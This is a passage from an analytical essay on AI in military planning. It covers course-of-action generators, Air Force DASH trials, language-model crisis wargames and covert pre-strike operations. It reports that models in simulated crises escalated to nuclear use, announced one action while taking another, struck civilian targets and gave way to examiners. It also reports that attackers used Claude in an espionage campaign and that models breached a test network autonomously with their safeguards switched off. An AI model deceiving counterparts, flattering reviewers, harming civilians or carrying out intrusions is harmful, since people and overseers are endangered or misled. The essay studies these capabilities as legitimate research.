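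This tested speed and competence more than invention. The scripted enemy held fixed positions at the crossings. The doctrine in the instructions listed standard manoeuvres such as the flank attack, which probably steered the model towards familiar plans. The simulator scored the finished plans, but nobody fed the scores back to the model for another try. COA-GPT therefore had a proposer and a tester but hardly any search. The obvious next step would be to let a much stronger 2026 model revise its plan thousands of times in response to the simulator's results.

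A current South Korean design covers more of the staff's work. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, propose a chain of specialized models:

- A language model reads the order from above and extracts the mission and its constraints.
- Other models analyse the terrain and combine sightings of the enemy with enemy doctrine to estimate where the unseen units are.
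- A generator produces many courses of action.
- A wargame model plays them against the enemy's most likely plan and compares their chances of success and expected losses.
- The commander sees the reasons for the ranking and decides.

Park and colleagues propose this design but report no trials of it. They also leave out strategy because it involves politics and diplomacy. I expect the design to favour conventional plans, though they do not discuss this.

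The wargame model would learn from doctrine, past battles and plans that officers had judged best, and would assume that the enemy also follows doctrine. Its training data would contain few precedents for an unusual plan.

Developers are also automating the assessment of results. In *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs*, Zhang and Li (2025), from a Chinese state-owned electronics group, used language models to turn the output of simulated battles into written evaluations in one to five minutes. They graded the quality of the reports, with layout counting for a fifth of the mark, but did not test whether following the reports' advice won more battles.

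### What DARPA wanted from SCEPTER

DARPA, the Pentagon agency that funds long-shot research, set out to build something like a chess engine for war. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA SCEPTER project seeks to develop battle planning for complex military engagements* (2022) reported that the agency invited proposals in January 2022. DARPA's *SCEPTER* describes the aim as discovering "novel and surprising courses of action" by exploring military engagements at machine speed. Fast, simplified models would explore the engagements, and detailed simulators and human reviewers would then check the few best plans.

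Aaron Kofford, who managed the programme, called it "a pretty crazy idea" in 2023. Kofford said chess is "well-bounded" because each player has a short, clearly defined list of moves, while a force leaving its base has an endless one. Three contractors tried different ways of shortening the list. Charles River Analytics combined machine learning with human rules of thumb. Parallax had experts draw flowcharts of events and possible responses for software to explore. One flowchart had almost a thousand events. BAE Systems used the output of detailed military simulators to build simpler copies that run much faster, and experts judged which details could be left out.

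*Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming* (2024) also argues that planners generally have to apply intuition early to keep the search small, because war is so complex. But these shortcuts can remove the plans that experts would not think of. In the invented campaign, an expert might remove the woods from Blue's list because they contain nothing worth holding. That would cut the 27 sequences to 8, and the best remaining plan would score 11.

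DARPA reports exploring scenarios with up to 10,000 simulated actors at 10,000 to 100,000 times real speed. At the top speed, a month-long campaign takes about 26 seconds, so one copy of the simulator could run about 3,300 a day. It would take about 34 days to run as many campaigns as the 112,000 practice battles that COA-GPT's rival used to learn a single river crossing. Many copies can run at once, so the limit is mainly cost.

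The main published results come from a contractor, Charles River Analytics. The company says that in the first phase its system played games lasting more than a day, compared with about 15 minutes for earlier systems. It also says the system cut training time by a factor of 1,000 and produced plans that people could understand. DARPA then gave the company $9.9 million for a second phase. The engineering gains are useful, but the announcement includes no example of a surprising plan and no comparison with a human staff.

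In an older RAND study, *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) connected reinforcement learning to a standard Pentagon combat simulator and had it plan very simple attacks on air defences. The software learned to coordinate strike aircraft with jammers and decoys. Air forces have done this for decades, but it is encouraging that the software arrived at a sound tactic by itself.

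DARPA has continued to pursue automated planning. *Improving Battle Planning through AI*, a call for proposals that closed in June 2025, sought to separate generating plans from evaluating them, with models that could evaluate a plan 100,000 times faster than real time. A newer DARPA programme, DISCORD, includes an "Asymmetric Advantage Engine" for generating strategies quickly, according to Sweetspot (2026), a service that tracks government contracts. Proposals were due in July 2026, so it is too early for results.

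### Scharre's argument from games to command

Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger and Pentagon official now at the Center for a New American Security, has made the fullest case that these habits of play could carry over to war. Games are a useful comparison because both sides have the same pieces or units, so a machine that wins has usually done so by making better or faster decisions.

Scharre's first point is that software can attend to more places at once than people can. AlphaGo attacks in several parts of the board at the same time, while people tend to concentrate on one. In StarCraft II and the team game Dota 2, software can take in the whole map, but a human player has to look at one part at a time. A headquarters with the same ability could coordinate attacks on many fronts and move units as soon as they were no longer needed where they were.

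Machines also take risks differently. AlphaGo maximizes its chance of winning, not its margin of victory, so it plays safe once it is ahead. AlphaZero gives up chess pieces early for an advantage that appears much later. OpenAI's Dota 2 bots attacked with badly wounded characters when the odds justified it, while people would usually have retreated. Scharre thinks machines are better than people at matching the risk to the situation, but not bolder or more timid overall.

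A machine can also press an opponent without pause. One of the Dota 2 team's opponents reported feeling "pressured at all times in the game". In *Interview with a drone expert on the future of AI warfare*, Scharre says that combat has lulls because people need to recover, and AI does not. He uses Iraq in 2003 to show what better and faster command can do. American bombing disrupted Iraqi headquarters and radio links during a rapid advance, and Iraqi commanders kept reacting to positions the Americans had already left.

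The argument is strongest for headquarters work. An AI staff could replan all night, but tank crews would still need sleep and their tanks would still need fuel. Attacking everywhere also takes more ammunition than attacking in one place. Drones would remove some of the human limits, but they would still need supplies. Matching risk to the situation requires a reliable estimate of the chance of winning, which AlphaGo could get by playing millions of games.

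In Scharre's own examples, the StarCraft II and Dota 2 systems seemed to rely heavily on their superb handling of small units, perhaps at the expense of long-term planning, because this was an easier way to win. A military system trained in the same way might become excellent at skirmishes without needing to learn how to plan a campaign. The success in Generals.io, where a player makes only one move per turn, suggests that this is not inevitable.

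Scharre has been too cautious about timing. In a December 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he put wider use of AI to generate courses of action perhaps 15 to 20 years away, but by autumn 2026 Maven could already draft them.

### What a game supplies

Generals.io shows how much a game helps a machine find plans. Its rules are fixed, fit on a page or two, and leave no dispute about who won. Straka and colleagues checked their simulator by replaying 10,000 real games, and every square matched on every turn. On one chip, the simulator can run up to nearly 43 million turns a second, so each second covers about eight months of live play.

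Ataraxos could learn to guess the enemy's hidden pieces because it had the correct answers after each practice game. Intelligence officers, by contrast, may wait years to learn where an enemy's units really were, and sometimes they never find out.

Sokota and colleagues think practical AI is now within reach for many strategic problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed". Since Ataraxos, a sceptic about military AI can no longer say that machines are unable to cope with hidden forces on this scale, and has to argue instead that nobody can build a good enough simulator of the war in question. That is probably true of a whole war, but much less clearly true of an air campaign or a convoy route. If the simulator is wrong, the search will find plans that work only inside it.

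### Telling a new plan from a good one

New plans are easy to produce. In the invented campaign, for example, Blue could capture the port and then leave it for the woods. Few officers would think of this plan, which scores 1.

A plan is new if experienced people facing the same problem would not have proposed it. The direct test is to give the same situation to perhaps twenty staffs and see whether any of them proposes the plan. AlphaGo's estimate that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing its move 37 against Lee Sedol was a statistical version of this test. That estimate was based on 30 million human moves, and nobody has a comparable collection of campaign plans. Novelty also depends on who is judging, since a plan that surprises its own side's staff will not surprise an enemy whose AI has also found it.

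A good plan achieves its aim with acceptable losses against an enemy who is trying to stop it. To judge the machine's plan, testers should compare it with the best human plan for the same forces. They should run both plans against skilled human opponents, in a different simulator from the one that produced the machine's plan. They should also vary the assumptions, since the withdrawal from the hill failed once Red had one more battalion.

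SCEPTER relied partly on a simpler test. Kofford said planning experts would judge whether the output was useful. Experts can spot what a simulator leaves out, such as a bridge too weak for tanks, but they may reject a plan simply because it looks wrong. Professional commentators at first thought move 37 was a mistake. It would help to ask reviewers exactly how they expect a plan to fail, and then have someone play out that failure.

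Scharre expects commanders to review AI plans at first, and perhaps to trust them more once they see that the plans are better than their own. Commanders need a record of how the plans performed to judge this, and in peacetime that record can only come from trials.

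## What trials of AI planners have found

Commanders still have little evidence from trials of AI planners, and much of it comes from the US Air Force. In 2025 the service began short experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software companies and a team of the Air Force's own programmers get about two weeks to build tools for one part of a battle staff's work. The organizers then compare how crews perform with and without the tools.

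### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The first DASH, in summer 2025, used problems that ranged from striking an enemy target to refuelling friendly aircraft. Breaking Defense reported that, in the Air Force's initial analysis, crews with the AI tools handled twice as many problems and produced three times as many valid solutions as crews without them. Machine errors were about as common as human ones.

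In the second experiment, the tools had the narrower job of matching weapons to targets. People using traditional methods produced three options in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, roughly 400 times faster per option, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). But Major General Robert Claude, who works on the Air Force's battle management programme, said that some of the machine options would not have worked. The mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather.

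The official account is more favorable. In *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Both accounts may be right, since people make mistakes too, but neither gives the human error rate. Henley also reports that one tool's recommendations were valid 70 percent of the time, and says a single change to its algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent.

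Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes to review those for one problem. If 70 percent were valid, the officer would have to find the 90 that were not.

In the third experiment, in September 2025, American, Canadian and British operators had to write whole tactical courses of action, for example to move aircraft whose base had been damaged or to protect a disabled Navy ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that people took about 19 minutes and that 48 percent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The AI tools took less than a minute, and the best of them scored 97 percent.

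Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, listed several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organizers had deliberately given the human crews tasks outside their training and put them under stress. Most of the crew members knew air operations, but they had one hour to solve problems that also involved other services. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing documents, which the people often forgot or misremembered under pressure. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up all the data and rewritten the narrative parts so that its software could process them.

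The comparison also sets the best machine against the typical human. Suppose all seven teams' tools were equally good, each producing valid plans 90 percent of the time, and judges scored 30 plans from each. There would be about a three in four chance that at least one tool got 29 or more right, a score of about 97 percent or higher. Luck of this kind could explain a few points of the gap, but nowhere near all of it. The published accounts don't say how many plans the judges scored, or whether they knew which plans came from machines.

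The general cited weather as an example of what the tools got wrong in the second experiment, but the third experiment did not fully simulate it. Human controllers added effects such as airfield closures by hand.

A crew with an hour to solve an unfamiliar problem would probably do well to start from an AI draft. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. The experiment is much weaker evidence about experienced planners working on familiar kinds of problems. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

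Later trials have been harder and have produced fewer numbers. An Air Force exercise described by DefenseScoop (2025) added stronger threats, bad weather, scarce weapons and closed air bases. In May 2026 an experiment called MASH linked three tools. The first proposed what to do about a target, the second chose the weapon and the third added the supporting forces. Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking. A week later, with the tool, the team could do five or six in that time. It had also practiced for a week, so the tool may not account for all of the improvement.

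In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said that analysis of the MASH data was continuing. The official account of the next DASH, in July 2026, gives no scores (Henley, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*). In it, Ohlund says that the experiments are moving towards game theory and ambiguous problems with "no perfect answer". Such problems are closer to strategy, but they will make it much harder to judge whether a plan is "viable".

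### Thunderforge and the 36 percent

Thunderforge handles larger plans than DASH. IEEE Spectrum's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames* describes several AI agents that critique a war plan from the viewpoints of different parts of the force and point out weaknesses that human planners have missed. US Indo-Pacific Command tried some of these functions in a tabletop exercise in June 2025. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) had reported that the command would use Thunderforge in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which the headquarters faces a simulated enemy. The command does not appear to have published any scores.

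The only number in circulation is a 36 percent saving in time, which comes from Scale AI, one of the companies building the system. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* is a sponsored eBook for military staffs. Its advertisement applies the figure to "strategic and operational planning time", which covers far more than mission analysis. The advertisement also promises results from Thunderforge, but doesn't quite state that the 36 percent is one of them. It doesn't state who ran the comparison, how many staffs took part, what the task was or whether the faster plans were as good, so the figure is a sales claim until someone publishes those details.

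Scale AI is more careful in *The Agentic Coalition* (July 2026), which describes agentic planning systems as under development and testing and leaves "operational evidence" to later papers. The paper says that a plan for a whole theatre of war can take up to two years to write. A 36 percent saving would cut that to about 15 months. That would help, but it would hardly solve the problem the paper describes, which is that plans go out of date before anyone needs them.

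The same paper predicts that the larger gain will come from wargaming, which staffs in a crisis often drop first because it takes too long. If AI lets a staff test four plans in a week when it would otherwise have tested none, the number of plans tested is a better measure of the gain than the hours saved.

Small Wars Journal described an experiment at the Army's Command and General Staff College that compared a traditional human staff on mission analysis with a staff that used AI agents, some of them filling in for specialists it lacked. It reported that the agents made the work significantly more efficient and did well on written products, but still needed human oversight. With only one staff on each side, much of the difference could have come from the people on them.

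### Staffs built around AI, and staffs misled by it

If AI can do this much staff work, commanders may want a different kind of staff. In July 2025 Jensen and Strohmeyer, in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a CSIS report, compared three designs:

- The Networked Staff keeps today's sections, such as intelligence and logistics, makes them smaller and gives each its own AI agent.
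- The Relational Staff gives the commander competing teams of agents, each of which runs a whole planning cycle in seconds.
- The Adaptive Staff organizes a few people around a continuous loop, in which some agents draft plans and others adjust them to supplies, readiness and the enemy's likely approach.

The test cases were three campaigns from Chinese doctrine: a blockade, a missile and air bombardment, and a landing. The Adaptive Staff scored highest in all of them. Experienced officers helped to develop and criticize the designs in three workshops, but ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude did the scoring, based on descriptions of the staffs. The three models were trained on much of the same material, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent judges would be.

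Jensen and Strohmeyer also report that small staffs produced more viable options faster than large traditional ones. That is plausible, but it too needs a test with real staffs, and they propose one: a multiyear series of wargames between competing designs. The Pentagon's AI office paid for the report and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, which is some reason to have someone else run the test.

The US Army War College has observed real people using AI in wargames, with less favorable results. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a game about the Pacific, played on 18 July 2025, in which one team had Donovan, a Scale AI system running OpenAI's GPT-4o. The team asked it for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players saw the flaw half an hour into play, but one of them still said, "The machine said it was okay."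 They nearly lost the game because they were slow to change course.

Human staffs also stick to their first plan, and one team without a comparison group can't show that AI makes this worse. Still, the team's experience is a concern given the third DASH, where operators trusted the tools more as the days went on. More trust is good only if the tools are reliable, and people who have just watched a machine produce good options are likely to check the next one less carefully.

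In a second exercise, Army strategists had to propose a US response to a Chinese cyberattack, and Donovan's output never mentioned Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf see this omission as a failure of abductive reasoning, which they define as inference about unprecedented problems. They draw the stronger conclusion that generative AI is incapable of such reasoning by design.

The exercise doesn't support that. The students didn't mention Taiwan either, and a human facilitator noticed the omission. Taiwan is also not a new consideration in a crisis between the United States and China. A simpler explanation is that the model kept to the problem as the scenario and the students had framed it. That is a fault in an adviser, but different instructions might fix it. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal.

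There is also an anecdote on the other side, from a planning wargame described in Small Wars Journal (2026). An AI acting as umpire calculated losses from the Army's tables, assuming that air and artillery support was fully available. The human planners had assumed, without noticing, that the support would have only marginal effects. When the staff reran the turn with marginal artillery and air support, friendly combat power fell to 55 percent. With one of the two fully effective, it fell to 65 or 70 percent.

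The AI had therefore exposed a hidden assumption but hadn't shown that it was wrong, because real air support may well be less effective than the tables indicate. A staff benefits from debating the assumption openly whether or not it is correct.

*Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) describes a more systematic trial, in which the college gave its oral examination to ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2 in February and March 2026. Three faculty panels questioned the models aloud, with impromptu follow-ups, and graded them on the same scale as the college's student officers. All four passed. Claude averaged 3.98 out of 4.333, equivalent to an A, and the others averaged between 3.28 and 3.38, a B+.

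Claude led on every panel, so the ranking is probably real. The statistics overstate its certainty because they treat the 57 grades as separate observations, when only eight examiners awarded them and several graded each performance. All eight knew they were examining machines, so Boyce and colleagues recommend that future examiners read anonymous transcripts.

Passing shows a command of strategic ideas, which is useful but does not show that a model can plan a war. The follow-up questions revealed more. When an examiner challenged Claude on a planning error, it answered, "Of course. You're right," and faculty noted that all the models gave way instead of defending a position. Giving way was correct if the examiner was right, but it would be worrying if a model also abandoned a sound objection because a general disliked it. A future examination could test for this by having examiners challenge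 some answers they know to be good.

### Language models in invented crises

Other researchers have put language models in charge of simulated countries to see what they do. Two studies from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues had models run countries that could negotiate, arm or attack. *Human vs. Machine*, by Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with people in the same wargame. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall's October 2025 benchmark, measured legal and moral risk. Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026).

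| Study | Models | Design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rivera and colleagues | GPT-3.5, two versions of GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 | Eight countries, all run by the same model, over 14 simulated days |
| Lamparth and colleagues | OpenAI models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation | A fictional US–China crisis, also played by 214 national security experts |
| Drinkall | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5, Llama 3.1 | 90 simulated conflicts across three regions |
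| Payne | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash | 21 games between two nuclear-armed states |

All five models in Rivera's trials escalated at times, in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up arms against each other, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In 95 percent of Payne's games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, though all-out nuclear attack was rare. The two results are not evidence of a trend, because Payne's games began in a nuclear crisis and gave each side a series of increasingly violent options, while one of Rivera's scenarios began without a crisis.

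Payne found that GPT-5.2 was restrained, even passive, in games with no fixed end, but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. This is the study's most useful finding for anyone designing a trial, because a researcher who had run only one version of the games would have been wrong about how the model behaved in the other.

Payne let each side announce one action and take another, and the models did so without being prompted to deceive. Claude Sonnet 4 tended to keep its word when the stakes were low, but to go further than it had announced when they rose. The models also wrote at length about what their opponents believed and would do next. This goes well beyond the behaviour in the 2024 studies and is strong evidence that language models can bluff. But their opponents were other language models, which may be easier to read than a foreign leader.

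None of Payne's models chose to give way, even when losing badly, though real leaders sometimes do. It is unclear whether the models would behave like this with real power, because nobody dies in the game and a model that recognizes it as a game may play to win.

Lamparth's comparison of models with human experts is the best check on these findings. The two groups broadly agreed at a high level but differed significantly on particular actions and in how aggressively they interpreted their instructions. When a model simulated the discussion within a team, the players it imagined were implausibly agreeable. Telling it that the players were all pacifists, or all aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to the outcome. Newer models may do better, but anyone planning to use AI players as the enemy in a trial should first check that they vary as much as human enemies do.

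Drinkall examined which targets the models would hit. All three broke the laws of war by attacking civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, nearly four times as many as Gemini 2.5 with 0.90. The models also chose actions that risked more civilian casualties as a conflict went on, and the score for this risk rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

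These were ordinary commercial models, and Drinkall does not claim to predict how systems adapted for military use would behave. The important result is the difference between models. When the Pentagon replaced the models behind Maven in 2026, officials publicly compared them on speed and on how much users liked them. A fourfold difference in unlawful strikes would matter much more, and the benchmark shows that testers could check for one before a model goes into service.

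The newest models named in any of these trials date from early 2026, and stronger ones have come out since. Some of the weaknesses described above have probably been overcome, and the successes probably understate what a late-2026 model could do.

### What a better trial would measure

These trials measure speed, whether a judge thinks a plan looks sound, or what a model does in a text simulation. None tests whether the plan would win a real campaign, and a judge's approval is a poor substitute. The German generals who doubted the Ardennes plan might well have failed it if they had scored it for viability, as in the third DASH.

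A better trial would test plans against each other. Three kinds of staff would plan the same campaign with the same forces and deadline: experts alone, experts with AI, and AI alone. The experts would be people who do this kind of planning for a living, whom the third DASH deliberately avoided using. Each staff would play both sides of the scenario, in case one side has the easier task.

The players and umpires shouldn't know who wrote which plan. Even with the names removed, a machine's speed and prose reveal which plans are its own, so clerks could put every plan into the same format and hand them all over at the deadline. Other officers would then carry out the plans.

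Umpires should keep some of the rules hidden. They might decide in advance that an ally will close its airspace on the fourth day, or that a damaged port will take twice as long to reopen as the briefing suggests, and let the players find out. A planner will perform worse under these rules if it has only learned how the simulator behaves, or if it doesn't check for what the briefing leaves out. Wilcox and Metcalf were trying to demonstrate the second fault.

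In a trial of an AI planner, the enemy should be played by people who are free to change their approach and want to win. They should play the same AI repeatedly, as Niemeijer did against Ataraxos at Stratego, because an AI that beats a staff once may lose the fifth game after the staff has worked out its habits. The organizers should define success beforehand by the campaign's objective and the losses each side can accept, so that nobody can claim victory based on the number of targets hit.

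Showing that an AI staff plans better than human experts takes more games than military exercises usually provide. If the AI staff's true win rate against equally equipped experts is 80 percent, a trial of about 20 games would have an 80 percent chance of showing that it is better, by the usual statistical standard. If the true rate is 65 percent, which would be a very large advantage in war, the trial would need about 85 games for the same chance. Pacific Sentry, for example, is held only once a year. A proper trial would therefore have to use games that last a day or two. The easiest things to cut from a short game are supply, allies and politics, which are much of what makes a campaign hard to plan.

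## Many small hidden actions before an open strike

None of those trials tested whether an AI could prepare an attack in secret, which one side would have to do to win a war before the other noticed it. Diffuse pre-strike operations are many small actions that prepare an attack and are spread over time, place and type. The attacker wants each action to go unnoticed or to seem unrelated to the others. A truck crossing a border, a rented warehouse and a stolen password are all everyday events, so they may seem unrelated even when the same people are behind them.

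A strike of this kind involves five tasks. The attacker has to gain access to the enemy's territory or networks, place the means of attack there, and keep them hidden until the strike. The attacker also has to coordinate the preparations so that no part is late or exposed for longer than necessary, and set off all the parts together, because the first one alerts the enemy to the others. People have done all this without much help from AI, most famously in two attacks in June 2025.

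### Spider's Web and Rising Lion

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked Russian bomber bases with small drones hidden in trucks. CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* reports that planning began more than 18 months earlier and that Ukrainian operatives smuggled about 150 drones into Russia. Russian truck drivers, who did not know what they were carrying, parked near the bases at set times. The drones took off too close to the bases for air defences to react. By then the operatives had left Russia.

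CSIS names four bases, the farthest more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. The Washington think tank CEPA counts five because it includes one in the Amur region, where Russia reported an attack but nobody has confirmed any damage. Only 117 of the roughly 150 drones flew, so the operation succeeded despite losing about a fifth of its drones and perhaps one of its targets.

Ukraine says the attack damaged or destroyed 41 aircraft, while CEPA cites open-source estimates of at least 22. *Walking Into Spiderwebs* (Weaver, 2025), published five days after the attack, put the confirmed minimum at 13 (12 bombers and a transport plane). That is one aircraft for every three drones by Ukraine's count and one for every nine by the lowest. Even the lowest count is a serious loss, since Russia no longer makes these bombers. Some of them can also carry nuclear weapons, which raises separate dangers.

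Nobody has shown that AI had any part in planning Spider's Web. The planning started by the end of 2023, when language models were far weaker than they are now. The reports about AI concern the drones' flight and aim:

- CSIS thinks AI probably helped to steady and aim the drones, but finds no public confirmation that any of them attacked by itself.
- Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) mentions reports that Ukraine trained software on old Soviet aircraft in museums.
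- CEPA found no direct evidence of AI guidance, and credits the success to planning, creativity and deception.
- Weaver, a computer security researcher who also develops autonomous drones, found nothing to support claims of full autonomy. The published footage looked like people flying by remote control, and the drones took off at intervals, where software could have launched twenty at once.

The attack kept causing disruption in Russia after it was over. Weaver describes reports of huge traffic jams as police inspected trucks, and considers it impossible to search all of the more than six million container units that pass through Russian ports each year. That may be an exaggeration, because if a proper search took two people two hours, the ports would need roughly 13,000 full-time inspectors, which a large state could afford. But the delays would probably cost more than the inspectors, and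 trucks that never go near a port would still need checking. Chatham House makes the same point about Rotterdam, Hamburg and Los Angeles.

Israel opened its attack on Iran, Operation Rising Lion, in a similar way on 13 June. According to CSIS's *Ungentlemanly Robots*, Israeli commandos had reportedly placed small explosive drones inside Iran months earlier. The drones struck air-defence radars and communications. Minutes later, more than 200 aircraft began striking more than 100 nuclear and military targets and killed senior commanders. In this case, the hidden preparations helped a large air force attack but could not have replaced it.

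CSIS argues that this combination shrinks the time for managing a crisis from hours or days to minutes. It also attributes Iran's weak first response, about 100 drones, to shock. But it published that judgement during the operation, and Iran fired hundreds of ballistic missiles at Israel over the following days. There were also clear public signs that war was coming. Two days before the attack, the United States had ordered staff to leave its embassy in Baghdad. But Iran's leaders did not know when the war would start or that part of the attacking force was already in the country. CSIS refers to "AI-enabled" intelligence as part of the new way of fighting but does not describe anything AI did in Iran.

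### Waiting inside an enemy's networks

An attacker can secretly gain access to a computer network in peacetime and save it for a war. In February 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI, the National Security Agency and allied agencies warned in a joint advisory that a Chinese state group known as Volt Typhoon had broken into the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organizations. Many of the targets had little value for spying, so the agencies judged that the group was preparing to disrupt those services in a major crisis or war. China denies this.

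The group had kept its access to some of the networks for at least five years. It had therefore gained that access by early 2019, when no AI agent could have run such an operation. The intruders could wait that long because they behaved much like ordinary system administrators, so security teams had little to notice.

| Part of the work | Spider's Web | Rising Lion | Volt Typhoon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
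| Gaining access | Smuggling by covert routes | Commandos in Iran | Break-ins to networks |
| Placing the means | Drones in trucks near the bases | Drones near radars and communications | Lasting access, with no damage done |
| Staying unnoticed | Drivers who did not know their cargo | Little is public | Activity that looked routine |
| Keeping in step | Set times and places for the drivers | Drones timed to strike minutes before the aircraft | Not needed so far |
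| Triggering together | Remote control | Coordinated opening strikes | Not done so far |
| Known role of AI | Possible help with flying and aiming | None described | None reported |

Attackers lose stored access over time, and AI may make them lose it faster. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying that AI lets software makers find and fix flaws faster than ever. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. Suppose an attacker loses 5 percent of its footholds each month to repairs, new machines and changed passwords. After 18 months, the length of Ukraine's preparation, about 40 percent would be left. The attacker would have to keep breaking in to replace the lost footholds,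 and each new break-in could be noticed.

### What AI could add

Coordinating many tasks mostly means tracking which ones depend on others. An operation with 100 tasks has 4,950 pairs that might affect each other, and one with 1,000 tasks has nearly half a million. Ordinary planning software can already handle the links that people enter into it, and the US Navy used charts of such links in the 1950s to build its Polaris missile submarines. AI's advantage would be finding links that nobody entered, for example by reading a local news report and working out that roadworks will delay two trucks.

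An AI could also rework the plan whenever a part failed. If a driver fell ill, it could compare every remaining route and timetable in seconds, but the new instructions would still have to reach people in the field. An enemy could intercept each message, so a plan that adapts constantly is harder to hide. The attacker can send fewer messages by letting each part of the operation decide more for itself. An article in Just Security, an online journal on law and security policy, discusses small AI models that would sit on a compromised system and make tactical decisions locally. However, the parts can then become poorly coordinated or act too early.

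A third possible gain is that fewer people would need to know the plan. Spider's Web stayed secret for a year and a half, even though many people must have worked on it. If AI agents did most of the staff work, fewer people could talk, defect or make a careless phone call. The computers holding the whole plan would then become an enemy's obvious target.

The largest near-term gain is probably in running many cyber operations at once. Just Security's article describes autonomous agents that could each do the work of a hacking organization and target a country's banks or energy companies in parallel. Legis1, which covers the US Congress, summarizes a Congressional Research Service report on an early case, an espionage operation that Anthropic detected in September 2025. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state group and said the attackers used Claude to do most of the work against about thirty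 organizations but got into only a few.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, a RAND paper from July 2026, Sulmeyer (2026) explains why such operations could matter more in future than they have so far. Nearly all known uses of cyber weapons have been tactical, despite their reputation as strategic instruments. This is because attackers could not confidently predict the effects of their operations, had to work around complex rules on classified information, and could not assemble enough experts to carry out sophisticated attacks on a large scale. Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon cyber official, thinks the shortage of experts has mattered most, and expects AI agents to relieve it.

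### A test on a simulated network

The best evidence for Sulmeyer's view appeared five months later. On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published the results of a test on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run without human help. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), and the quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. With 12 successes in 12 runs, we can be fairly confident that the true success rate under those conditions is above 75 percent.

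The network was a reasonable imitation of a careful company's. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a network that had gone through a security design review and had no deliberately planted way in. In April 2026 the best result was on a small, weakly defended network called The Last Ones. The Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed that attack in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 of its 32 steps on average. A clear success against much better defences eight months later is very fast progress.

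Three conditions made the new test easier than a real attack. The AI Security Institute had switched off the cyber safeguards that the public versions of the models have. A setup mistake gave the models more initial access than the designers intended. No security team was watching. The institute had acknowledged in an earlier report that its test ranges lacked active defenders, defensive software and any penalty for setting off alerts.

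A state with its own model would not be held back by OpenAI's safeguards, so the first condition matters less for military use than for ordinary crime. The absence of defenders matters more, because setting off an alarm had no consequence for the model and the test therefore didn't measure stealth. The result is strong evidence that AI can gain access to a network, but almost no evidence about whether it can keep that access unnoticed for months, as Volt Typhoon did and as hidden preparation for war would require. A useful next test would leave the model on a defended network for weeks and count how often the security team found it.

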